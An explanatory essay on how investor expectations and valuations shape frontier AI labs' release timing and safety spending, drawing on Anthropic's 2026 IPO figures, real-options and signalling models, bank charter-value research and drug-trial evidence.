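# How Capital Market Expectations Shape the Pace and Safety Investment of AI Developers

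## What a high valuation says about an AI developer's future

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the best-known independent labs, while Google runs one inside a much larger business. Building and running these models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors supply much of that money. They pay mostly for profits that are some years away, which a lab will earn only if it wins a large share of a market that is still forming. A company's valuation is the total price investors put on it, and Anthropic's passed a trillion dollars in 2026.

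It is hard to predict how such a valuation will affect a company's conduct. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and its shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had spread over the weekend, so the rise may owe little to the delay. Still, the shares did not fall on news that the next model would be late, even though their price depends on future products.

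### How investors set the price

Young companies usually raise money in funding rounds, in which they create new shares and sell them to a small group of investors at a negotiated price. The valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares after the round. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The new investors therefore bought about 6.7% of the company, and the $965 billion figure comes from applying the price they paid per share to the whole company.

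An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. The company and its banks set an offer price after consulting large buyers. Anyone can then trade the shares, and the valuation changes with each trade. Two days before Anthropic's listing, its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The 980 million shares on offer were only about 5% of the total, so here too the price of a small fraction of the shares determined the valuation of the whole company.

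Anthropic's total valuation is also uncertain. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the same day's close at $1.3 trillion, about $450 billion below the $1.75 trillion figure. At $97.17 a share, the two valuations imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. Most likely, one count leaves out shares that the company has promised but not yet issued.

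### Splitting the price into present and future

A simple formula separates what investors pay for the business as it stands from what they pay for the business they expect:

valuation = steady profit ÷ required return + growth value

The required return is the yearly gain investors want for holding shares with a given level of risk. If a company will earn $10 a year forever and investors want 10%, they will pay $100, because $10 is 10% of $100. Discounting each future year's $10 by 10% a year and adding up the results also gives $100. Growth value is the company's valuation minus what investors would pay if its present profits continued forever without growing.

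Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after consuming $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, citing the prospectus). At that rate they would generate $7.8 billion a year, which is worth $78 billion at a required return of 10% if it never grows. The other $1.67 trillion of the $1.75 trillion first-day valuation, or roughly 95%, is growth value. To justify the price with no growth, Anthropic would need to earn $175 billion every year, about 22 times its present cash flow. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that the company's annualised revenue was about $80 billion in October. Even if all of that revenue were profit, it would support less than half the valuation without growth.

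The 10% is an assumption, and doubling a half-year figure is a crude way to estimate steady profit, but other reasonable inputs change the result less than one might expect. Sacra puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for nine months, or $8.8 billion annualized. In June, well before the prospectus, Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cited a company projection of $17 billion in cash flow by 2028. Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $81 billion in the IPO, and the value of that money does not depend on growth.

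| Inputs | Value without growth | Growth value as a share of $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| First-half cash flow doubled, 10% return | $78 billion | 96% |
| Nine-month cash flow annualised, 10% return | $88 billion | 95% |
| First-half cash flow doubled, 5% return | $156 billion | 91% |
| Projected 2028 cash flow, 10% return | $170 billion | 90% |
| First-half cash flow doubled, 10% return, plus cash and IPO proceeds | $291 billion | 83% |

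Some omissions are harder to fix by changing an input, because no clean figure for "steady profit" exists for a company like Anthropic. Operating cash flow does not count pay in shares, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company even though no cash leaves it. Under ordinary accounting, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the same half-year, which makes growth value the entire price. A correction in the other direction is just as plausible. Much of a lab's spending goes on training the next model, so a lab that stopped training would look very profitable until customers left for newer models elsewhere.

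The profits also depend partly on the shareholders. PitchBook (2026), a private-market data firm, noted before the listing that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest revenue counterparties.

Growth value is what remains of a valuation after subtracting the value that present cash flow supports, so it also includes any estimation errors and temporary shifts in investor sentiment. Anthropic's valuation fell by about $260 billion between the opening trade and the close on its first day, more than three times the $78 billion that its present cash flow supports, although the business had not changed.

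Some of the growth that investors expect comes from more sales in existing areas of use. The rest requires domain expansion, which means offering a product in new areas, such as new cities for a driverless taxi, new groups of patients for a drug, or new professions or higher levels of autonomy for an AI model. Sacra sees openings for Anthropic in finance, law, healthcare administration and drug research. Safety matters most at this point because a product that works well in one area can fail in another where nobody has tried it. Domain expansion can also lose a developer sales. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

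### How expectations reach a company's decisions

A valuation influences an AI developer's decisions only if investors' expectations reach the people who set launch dates and budgets, which can happen in several ways.

Runway is how long a company can operate before it needs new money. A lab with a short runway must soon persuade investors again, and a new product is more persuasive than completed safety tests. Anthropic's runway looks comfortable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments due in the following year. Labs that rely on private rounds are more exposed because investor sentiment can worsen before the next round. OpenAI, for example, reportedly cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion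 to $1.25 trillion, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Some pay in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones, and many private investors negotiate a veto over a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. Milestones based on launches or user numbers reward speed, while ones based on passing safety tests would reward care. Investors who are also suppliers or customers have additional influence, because by withdrawing they can reduce a lab's sales and funding at the same time.

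Labs give their staff shares, so a researcher's savings rise and fall with the valuation. According to Sacra, Anthropic offered in February 2026 to let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of stock at a valuation of about $350 billion. Those who kept their shares had a lot of money at stake in the months that followed, so arguing for a delay meant risking their own wealth. But the prospectus also warns that employees who joined for the safety mission might leave if they come to feel that the company has abandoned it. Whether share-based pay pushes a lab toward speed or caution probably depends on whom it has hired.

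Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, commits labs to the future more than anything else on this list. Labs order it years before they have the customers to pay for it. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure, and Sacra estimates that $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031. Much of the money is due whether or not the next model is ready. A lab can bear a short delay while its older products keep selling, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic's current models stayed on sale through the November delay. A long delay would leave the company paying for idle capacity, unless it found other uses for it. Investor sentiment can also affect a lab through its suppliers. 吕 reports that some $213.8 billion of the commitments come with termination rights or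 preconditions, such as a partner obtaining finance for a data centre.

Once a company lists its shares in America, it publishes accounts every quarter, and readers compare each quarter with the last. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after 144% the quarter before, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Safety investment (the money, staff, computing power and time that a company spends on preventing harm from its product) appears in such accounts immediately, as a cost or as slower sales, but the accidents it prevents never appear.

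Finally, shareholders elect directors, who can dismiss a chief executive. Founders often limit this power with special shares. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore choose caution at some cost to profit, but the public cannot compel them to, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose.

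### Seize the prize or protect it

A growth value of around 95% supports two opposite predictions.

Labs have a strong reason to release early if customers settle with one supplier and stay. A lab that waits then loses those customers for good, and the larger the market, the more it loses with each month of delay. Economists call moving early to stop a rival from moving first "pre-emption". But AI customers seem fairly mobile. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best. If so, a late release hurts a lab for some months, but the lab can win the work back with its next model.

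The same 95% can also support an argument for caution. Nearly all the value that Anthropic's shareholders own lies in the future, and one accident that led to a ban, ruinous lawsuits or a collapse of trust could wipe it out. A company in that position ought to test for longer and launch more narrowly than one with little to lose. But this argument works only if the accident would ruin the company, and only for harm that the company would have to pay for. According to Sacra's summary, the prospectus includes a warning that catastrophic liabilities could exceed Anthropic's insurance. Other people bear any damage beyond what the company is worth, so shareholders have no financial reason to count it.

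A high valuation cannot settle which of these arguments is right, because it raises both the gain from hurrying and the loss from an accident. Suppose hurrying raises a lab's chance of securing its growth value by two percentage points and its chance of an accident that destroys the whole company by one. At Anthropic's first-day figures, the expected gain is 2% of $1.67 trillion, about $33 billion, and the expected loss is 1% of $1.75 trillion, about $17.5 billion, so hurrying is worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the company were ten times smaller, because both amounts would shrink tenfold. If the two percentages were swapped, hurrying would not be worthwhile at any valuation. The decision depends on how much a head start is worth compared with how much danger hurrying adds, and a valuation doesn't measure either.

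The split between present and future business matters a little. If half of a company's valuation came from steady profits, an accident would destroy twice as much value as a head start could win. To be worthwhile, moving faster would then have to add at least two percentage points to the chance of success for every point it added to the risk of an accident. At Anthropic's split, it needs to add only slightly more than one.

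### What evidence could separate the two

If the drive to pre-empt rivals dominates, a rise in growth value should lead to shorter gaps between releases, earlier expansion into new domains and a smaller share of spending on safety. If the fear of losing everything dominates, it should lead to longer testing, narrower launches and more safety investment.

The best-funded developers may well move fastest, but that correlation would be weak evidence that investors' expectations speed them up. Investors like to back labs that are already fast, so the speed may have attracted the money. Money also buys compute and staff, which let a lab train more models even without investor pressure to launch. A third factor can also increase both speed and valuation. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat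 Research found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI now does part of the work. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $1.75 trillion in November 2026. Better AI tools would have raised both the speed and the valuation even without pressure from shareholders.

Investors' influence is easier to see when their expectations change and the technology does not. Anthropic's shares fell into the $70s in late November 2026, during a sell-off around a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*). If a lab changed its release plans after a fall like that, investors would be the likely reason. But this episode lasted only days, and labs plan over months. Long funding droughts, like those drug developers and self-driving companies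 have lived through, are a better test. Researchers could also compare rivals in the same market that have different sources of funding, or look for launches that cluster just before a funding round or a milestone payment.

An event study measures how a share price moved when news came out, after subtracting the whole market's movement. It can show whether investors punish delays more than accidents, but a founder with majority control may not care what investors want.

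Rivals, regulators and founders also affect how fast an AI developer moves, and investors' influence is easily confused with theirs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives keeping authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason for not halting development (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A lab with no outside shareholders could hold the same view and keep the same schedule.

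## Real options: when waiting is worth more than moving first

Long before frontier labs existed, economists studied when to invest in canals, oil leases and patents. They treat a company's chance to build or launch something as a real option, meaning a right, but not an obligation, to invest later. When the company exercises the option by going ahead, it gives up the chance to learn more first and usually can't get its money back. The option value of waiting is what the company gains by learning more before it makes a decision it can't undo.

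Suppose a launch costs $100 million, and the company will find out within a year whether the market is worth $160 million or $60 million, which are equally likely. A launch today earns $10 million on average. A company that waits can skip the launch if the market is worth only $60 million, so it earns $60 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $30 million on average. Waiting is worth about three times as much. Now suppose rivals would take 30% of the market during that year. The larger market would then be worth only $112 million to the company, the average gain from waiting would fall to $6 million, and the company should launch today.

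### How far above cost the value must rise

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked how profitable a project must look before a company should invest. They open with the example of a canal through the Everglades. Because a government can delay the canal but can't restore the swamp after building it, it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, which they calculate with a model.

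Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck simplified the model in their 1994 textbook, and Boyle and Guthrie (2001), in *Investment, Uncertainty, and Liquidity*, set out the simplified version. It uses five quantities:

- V is what the project would be worth if the company launched today, meaning the present value of all the profits it expects.
- I is the cost of launching, which the company cannot recover.
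- σ (sigma) is the volatility of V, or roughly how many per cent it moves up or down in a typical year.
- r is the interest rate on a safe loan.
- δ (delta) is the cost of waiting, the share of the project's value that the company gives up for each year it holds back.

V moves at random, as share prices do. The company picks a threshold, V*, and launches the first time V reaches it, gaining V* − I. That gain is worth less today because it lies in the future and may never come. The model therefore multiplies it by a discount factor, (V/V*)^β, which is smaller the further V has to climb. This makes the option worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β.

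The exponent β (beta) follows from what investors require. The discount factor is the price today of a claim that pays $1 when V reaches V*. After an adjustment for risk, that claim must grow at the safe rate r on average, or nobody would hold it at that price. Its average growth is (r − δ)β + ½σ²β(β − 1) a year. Setting this equal to r and solving for β gives

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

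The company then chooses the threshold that makes the option worth most. Raising V* by 1% raises the eventual gain by V*/(V* − I) per cent and lowers the discount factor by about β per cent. The best threshold is the one at which these two effects balance, so V*/(V* − I) = β, or

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

Since β is greater than 1 whenever waiting costs something, V* is greater than I. A firm that follows the usual rule of investing whenever the expected value exceeds the cost therefore launches too early. The table shows how much too early when r is 4%.

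| Volatility (σ) | Cost of waiting (δ) | β | Threshold (V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 × I |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 × I |
| 40% | 12% | 2.22 | 1.8 × I |
| 20% | 12% | 5.37 | 1.2 × I |

McDonald and Siegel found that a company should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs if the variance of the project's value (σ²) equals the discount rate (r) and the value (V) isn't expected to grow. Take a launch that costs $10 billion and would be worth $15 billion today. Launching now gains $5 billion. Waiting until V reaches $20 billion is worth $10 billion × (15/20)², or about $5.6 billion, even though V may never get there.

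Doubling the volatility raises the threshold to 3.7 times the cost. A company that has not launched gains more from a large rise in V than from a small one, but it loses no more from a large fall than from a small one, because it stays out either way. Profits from frontier AI are very uncertain, so on this consideration alone a lab should wait.

In the third row, rivals have raised the cost of waiting from 4% to 12% a year, and the threshold drops to 1.8 times the investment cost. With the lower volatility it drops to 1.2 times, which leaves little reason to wait. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a synthesis of this research, treats rivals whose arrival the company can foresee as a steady addition to the cost of waiting, and rivals who arrive at random as the risk of a sudden drop in profit. McDonald and Siegel had shown that a risk of V jumping to zero works like a higher discount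 rate. If a company faces an 8% chance each year that a rival makes its opportunity worthless, and the other figures are those of the second row, its threshold falls from 3.7 to about 2.2 times the investment cost, compared with 1.8 times for a steady 8% loss.

Growth value enters this model mainly through δ, the cost of waiting, which is the return investors require on the project minus the rate at which they expect its value to grow. If a late entrant can still share in that growth, δ is small, and a fast-growing market is a reason to wait. If the growth goes to the first entrant, δ is large. Investors who agree that a lab's market will be enormous can therefore still disagree on whether the lab should hurry.

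Investors also affect δ directly. When they become nervous and demand a higher return, δ rises and the threshold falls. V falls too, because a higher required return makes future profits worth less today. Nervous investors can therefore either speed up a launch or stop it.

The value of waiting also depends on how much of a launch a company can undo. McDonald and Siegel point out that if a company could always recover its costs, waiting would have no value. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, with some damage to its reputation. It cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has published for anyone to download, and it cannot easily get out of most of its compute contracts. Taken literally, the theory gives labs more reason to hesitate before ordering data centres than before releasing a model.

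### When a rival holds the same option

A higher δ is a crude way to describe competition because it takes rivals' behaviour as given, while real companies watch each other. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) starts with the extreme case, in which two identical companies hold the same option and the first to exercise it takes everything. Each wants to move just before the other, so the planned investment date gets earlier until the project is barely profitable. Waiting then has no option value, and the companies return to the ordinary rule of investing as soon as value exceeds cost. Competition among several companies that can all keep expanding has nearly the same effect.

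In most markets, the second company to move still earns something. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two companies, the threat of pre-emption makes leading and following equally profitable. If leading were more profitable, the follower would move slightly earlier to take the lead, and this would continue until the cost of moving too soon cancelled the advantage. With more than two companies, leading and following may not be equally profitable. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, two companies may both adopt the technology late and be better off for it.

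Weeds combines this race with the random movement of V, which in her model is the value of a patent. Two companies can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent. Each company doing research has a fixed chance per year of making the discovery, and once one succeeds, the other gets nothing. A company that starts early gets a period alone in the race, but it also pushes its rival to start, because waiting is no longer worthwhile.

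In Weeds's model, the chance that research succeeds each year strongly affects when companies start it. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and the patent's value has 40% volatility and no expected growth. If each company has a 20% chance of success per year, a company with no rival would start when the patent is worth about 4.5 times the cost of the research. With a rival, one of the two starts at about 1.5 times the cost, just above the break-even point of 1.2, and the other starts at about 3.9. If the chance of success is only 4% per year, a company with no rival would start at about 7.5 times the cost. Two rivals can both hold back until about 11.2, because a head start is worth little and starting would only trigger a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one starts to sprint.

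The outcome in which both companies wait is fragile, because in that second case an early race is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its plan alone. If each company believes the other is about to start, each does better by starting first, even though both would have been better off waiting. So a lab might prefer to delay but still launch early, only because it doubts that its rival will wait.

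Frontier AI has features of both cases. A lab learns quickly whether a new model works, as in the fast race. But customers seem ready to switch to whichever model is best, and rivals release comparable ones within months, so a head start is worth less than a patent. A lab that expects its early lead to become permanent, for example because its models speed up its own research, is much closer to the winner-takes-all case.

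### Fear of running out of money

None of these models limits how much money the company has. In Boyle and Guthrie's model, the company must pay for the launch out of its own cash, which rises and falls unpredictably, and it cannot raise more from outside. It launches earlier than a company with secure funding because, if it waits, it may be unable to pay for the launch later.

In their example, a launch costs $100. A company with secure funding should wait until V reaches $220, while one with exactly $100 in cash should launch at $141. The threshold rises slowly as cash builds up, to $180 with $150 in the bank and $200 with $250, so even a company with two and a half times the money it needs launches somewhat early. A company with less predictable cash flow launches earlier.

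Uncertainty about what the product will be worth is therefore a reason to wait, but uncertainty about whether the money will last is a reason to hurry. A swing in investor sentiment usually increases both, so the net effect is hard to predict. This may be one reason why, as Boyle and Guthrie note, researchers find little short-term connection between uncertainty and investment.

Grullon, Reppen and colleagues (2022) reach a partly different conclusion. In their model, a company can raise outside money only at a high cost. Companies with little cash must save up first and so wait longer, while companies with plenty of cash gain less from waiting. The two models may describe companies in different financial positions. A company that cannot yet afford a launch has to wait, while one that can afford it today but might not be able to next year has a reason to hurry.

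This is the clearest way capital markets alone could make a frontier lab rush. A lab with a short runway faces the problem in Boyle and Guthrie's example even if it has no rivals. They show that a company gains from protecting its cash flow against bad luck partly because the protection lets it delay. By the same logic, a lab that raises more money than it needs while investors are enthusiastic can choose to wait later.

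### Launching to impress investors

Investors know less about a company's prospects than its managers do, and they draw conclusions from what it does. *Corporate investment and financing under asymmetric information* (Morellec and Schürhoff, 2011) models a company whose insiders know that its prospects are good but cannot prove it. Launching early can convince outsiders because it costs more for a company with poor prospects, whose project is far below the threshold, than for one with good prospects. Outsiders therefore treat an early launch as good news, and companies with good prospects launch sooner, giving up much of the option value of waiting in return for better terms from investors.

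Whether signalling speeds up a launch depends on what the decision-maker gains from outsiders' beliefs. In Grenadier and Malenko's *Real options signaling games with applications to corporate finance* (2011), a manager launches too early if they benefit when outsiders think highly of the project, and too late if they benefit when outsiders think poorly of it. A young venture capital firm that wants a quick success to show the backers of its next fund is an example of the first case. A company that would rather not alert competitors to a good market could be an example of the second.

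Labs have reasons both to move first and to wait, but the motive to move first seems stronger when a funding round is close. Investors who learn that a lab has postponed a model can't easily tell whether it is running more safety tests or has a disappointing model. If they assume the model is disappointing, caution costs the lab money even when investors don't object to caution itself. A lab can reduce this problem by explaining the delay in a way outsiders can check, for instance by letting an independent evaluator confirm what it is testing.

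*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that managers can behave short-sightedly even when investors see through it. In its model, managers give up good long-term investments to raise current earnings and, with them, the share price. Investors expect this and discount reported earnings accordingly. If a manager refused to inflate earnings, investors would still apply the discount and undervalue the company, so all managers inflate even though none of them gains from it.

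Safety investment is an obvious candidate for this kind of cut because its benefit never shows up in the accounts. But Stein's argument does not always imply a faster pace. Entering a new market also costs money before it earns any, so a manager who wants to show good earnings this quarter might postpone domain expansion along with safety work. The effect depends on whether investors are currently rewarding profit or growth. If a company's price is mostly growth value, they are probably rewarding growth.

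### What shareholders have to lose

In the basic model, the most a company can lose by launching is the launch cost, I. A serious accident can also make it lose the rest of its business. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines the worse case, in which a catastrophe harms every competitor.

Limited liability means that shareholders lose at most the value of their shares. Suppose hurrying adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage to others, which adds $20 billion to the expected damage. If courts make the company pay as much as it can, shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion lose an extra $10 billion on average, or half of the added expected damage. Shareholders in a company worth $10 billion lose an extra $100 million, or 0.5% of it. Owners of a more valuable company therefore have reason to care about a larger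 share of the potential damage.

Banking provides the best-known evidence that owners with more to lose take more care. A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and its value lies in the future profits it allows the bank to earn. American deposit insurance charged every bank the same rate however risky its loans were, so owners could keep the winnings from a gamble and leave part of the losses to the insurer. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that valuable charters had kept owners careful, since a bank that failed would lose its charter. As competition grew, charters lost value, and banks bought riskier assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Keeley found that risk did rise as charter values fell.

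In *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, González found that among 251 banks in 36 countries, those under stricter regulatory restrictions had lower charter values and took more risk. If the restrictions caused this, a rule that makes a company less profitable can also make it less careful, even when the rule is meant to improve safety. Other studies of charter value and risk have given mixed results. The protective effect of charter value seems to weaken when a bank is already in trouble, because its owners have little left to lose and may gamble to recover.

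The argument is hard to apply to frontier labs because charter value came largely from protection against competitors, which labs lack. A bank that turned down a risky loan this year would still have its licence next year, so it lost little by being cautious. A lab's growth value depends on customers it has yet to win. In the launch model's terms, both kinds of firm have a valuable business, but the careful banks had a low δ and a lab may have a high one. Keeley's finding that banks became less careful when competition increased fits this reading.

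Punishment is also less certain for an AI lab than for a bank. A bank that fails loses its charter, but a lab may survive an accident. If shareholders expect the lab to survive, even a valuation in the trillions gives them little reason to be careful.

### A rule for one period of delay

A simple inequality can combine the main forces. Suppose a lab can launch now or spend one more period, say three months, on safety work. W is its valuation. The delay has one benefit and three costs for the shareholders:

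- Δp is the cut in the chance of an accident that ends the company, so the delay saves them Δp × W on average.
- ℓ is the share of the company's value that it loses to rivals by being late, which costs ℓ × W.
- f is the added chance that funding fails during the delay and the company collapses, which costs f × W.
- c is the cash cost of the delay, such as salaries and idle compute.

Waiting pays if Δp × W is greater than ℓ × W + f × W + c. (Products of these small percentages are too small to matter.) Dividing everything by W gives

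wait if Δp > ℓ + f + c/W

The valuation W cancels out of every term except the last, because a higher W raises the stakes on both sides in the same proportion.

| Situation | Δp | ℓ | f | c/W | Total cost | Better for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = $1 trillion, c = $5 billion | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | Wait |
| The same, but rivals gain more | 3% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% | Launch |
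| W = $10 billion, c = $0.5 billion | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 6.5% | Launch |

The delay gains shareholders $10 billion in the first row and loses them $10 billion in the second, although the danger and the valuation are the same in both. The third row shows the one direct advantage of a high valuation. A large company can absorb the expenses of a delay, which for a small company are high relative to the value it is protecting.

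This advantage shrinks if spending grows along with the valuation. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are $69.8 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. Even if a month's delay wasted all of that month's spending, the cost would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's first-day valuation, so its c/W is small. For a lab with similar compute bills and a tenth of the valuation, c/W would be above 3%, which alone would rule out the delay in the first row.

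Rivals mostly determine ℓ, and investors mostly determine f. Δp, the gain in safety, depends on what the lab does with the time, so it is close to zero if nobody tests anything during the delay. A valuation can still influence the decision indirectly, through f. A price that has risen on hopes of fast growth may fall sharply if growth slows, which raises f. A high price also lets the lab raise cash cheaply, which lowers f.

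Δp is the hardest term to estimate, and it cannot exceed the probability of an accident without the delay. If managers believe that the chance of a company-ending accident is 1%, they cannot expect testing to cut it by three percentage points, and under the rule they should launch in all three rows. Managers who underestimate the danger will therefore launch early even if their incentives are good. A delay is also worth less if the accident would destroy only part of the company's value. If the accident would cost 30% of the valuation, the delay in the first row would have to cut its probability by nearly seven percentage points to be worthwhile.

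The rule assumes that managers care about what the company is really worth. A manager who plans to sell shares next month also has reason to consider how far the share price will fall when the delay becomes public, even if it recovers later. The rule also leaves out what the company may learn while it waits. Tests might show that it should change the product or not launch it at all, and this possibility strengthens the case for waiting, as in the basic model.

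The rule also omits any harm to people outside the company that the company would not have to pay for. In the second row, launching leaves shareholders $10 billion better off than delaying. If the accident would also do $1 trillion of uncompensated damage to others, the delay would spare them $30 billion on average, three times what it costs shareholders. Some of the shareholders' cost is not a loss to society, because customers who leave for a rival still get a product and the rival gets the profit.

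## Large-sample evidence from drug trials and workplace injuries

Theory alone can't settle which way investors push a developer, and there are too few frontier labs to answer the question statistically. But economists have studied thousands of drug trials, which show how money affects a company's willingness to keep developing a doubtful product, and tens of thousands of workplaces, which show how financial pressure affects safety.

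### Each trial buys the right to run the next

An American drug company normally has to test a new drug on people in three phases before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will consider approving it. Phase I checks whether the drug is safe, usually on fewer than a hundred people. Phase II checks whether it works, on up to a few hundred patients. Phase III tests it on up to several thousand, which can reveal rarer side effects. After each phase the company can stop or pay for the next one, so paying for a trial buys it both information and a real option on the next trial. Economists therefore often use drug development as an example of a chain of options. A company can't skip a phase to save time, because the FDA wants the earlier results first.

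Mace (2023), in *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation*, gives typical costs and pass rates:

| Step | Average cost | Share of drugs that pass to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $25 million | 64% |
| Phase II | $60 million | 32% |
| Phase III | $250 million | 61% |
| FDA review | not given | 85% (approved) |

Together these rates imply that about 11% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. A company that committed to all three phases from the start would spend $335 million on every drug. A company that stops after bad results spends $25 million on Phase I for every drug, $60 million on Phase II for 64% of them and $250 million on Phase III for 20%, or about $115 million per drug on average. The option to stop therefore saves about $220 million per drug, but only if managers use it.

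### Young companies that kept weak drugs going

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested whether managers do use it by following 235 cancer drugs that listed companies took into trials between 1990 and 2002. They classed companies with annual revenue below $30 million as young. In practice, these companies had no drug on the market and often only one in trials. The others were mature firms, with drugs on sale and usually more in development.

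In their model, a company should start Phase II if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what the drug would be worth after a success, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. Suppose X is $200 million, A is zero and the trial costs $23.5 million, the average that Guedj and Scharfstein cite. The company should go on if p is at least 12%. But the managers of a one-drug company may lose their jobs if the drug fails, and their specialised knowledge loses much of its value. If avoiding that is worth $10 million to them, they will go on even when p is only 7%. An executive at a mature firm, who chooses among many drugs, keeps the job whichever one goes forward.

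The results fit this account, most of all for young companies with plenty of cash.

| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Young, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Young, $30 million or more in cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

(The middle row is what remains after subtracting the cash-rich companies from the total for all young ones.)

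Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients on average in the cash-rich companies' Phase II trials, against 12% in the mature firms' trials. The groups are small, and the gap in tumour response between young and mature firms is statistically significant in only some comparisons, but the gap in how many of their drugs reached Phase III is significant in all of them.

Young companies with little cash behaved much more like mature firms. They had to ask outside investors to pay for Phase II, and those investors can refuse to fund a drug that looks weak. Partners seem to have been less strict. Young companies had an alliance with another firm for 62.5% of their drugs, typically a large firm that helped pay for development in return for the right to sell the drug. Those drugs went forward about as often as the rest.

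Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that young companies were instead accepting a lower chance of success in pursuit of bigger payoffs. The young companies' drugs were about as novel as the mature firms', and those that reached the market sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million, though only seven of the young companies' drugs got that far. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which compares more than 3,000 projects at biotech and established drug companies, raises another difficulty. Companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so two groups can get different trial results even if both judge those results in the same way.

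Optimism is harder to rule out. Guedj and Scharfstein accept that the managers' personal benefit in their model could equally represent overconfidence in the drug. An overconfident manager with money continues development, while one without it has to convince less confident investors, so optimism predicts the same pattern. Signalling fits less well, because a company that pushed drugs forward to impress investors should do so most when it needed their money, yet the companies with the most cash pushed hardest.

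*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) separated these motives more cleanly by studying trial phases that finished later than the company had planned, using data on more than 10,000 trial projects from 1985 to 2019. The delays were unrelated to a drug's quality or expected sales, so they should not have made companies more willing to continue. But when a delay was one standard deviation longer (a typical difference from the average), the company was about 4 percentage points less likely to drop the drug, from a baseline of 31%. Delays caused by crowding at the trial sites had a similar effect.

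Neither a lack of other drugs nor a shortage of money explained this persistence. The effect was stronger where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. That fits signalling, because investors may take the end of a late project as bad news about the company or its chief executive. The effect was also twice as strong where the same chief executive was in charge throughout the phase, which fits pride or optimism better. Reluctance to drop a company's only product may still explain much of what Guedj and Scharfstein saw, but shareholders' expectations seem to have a separate effect.

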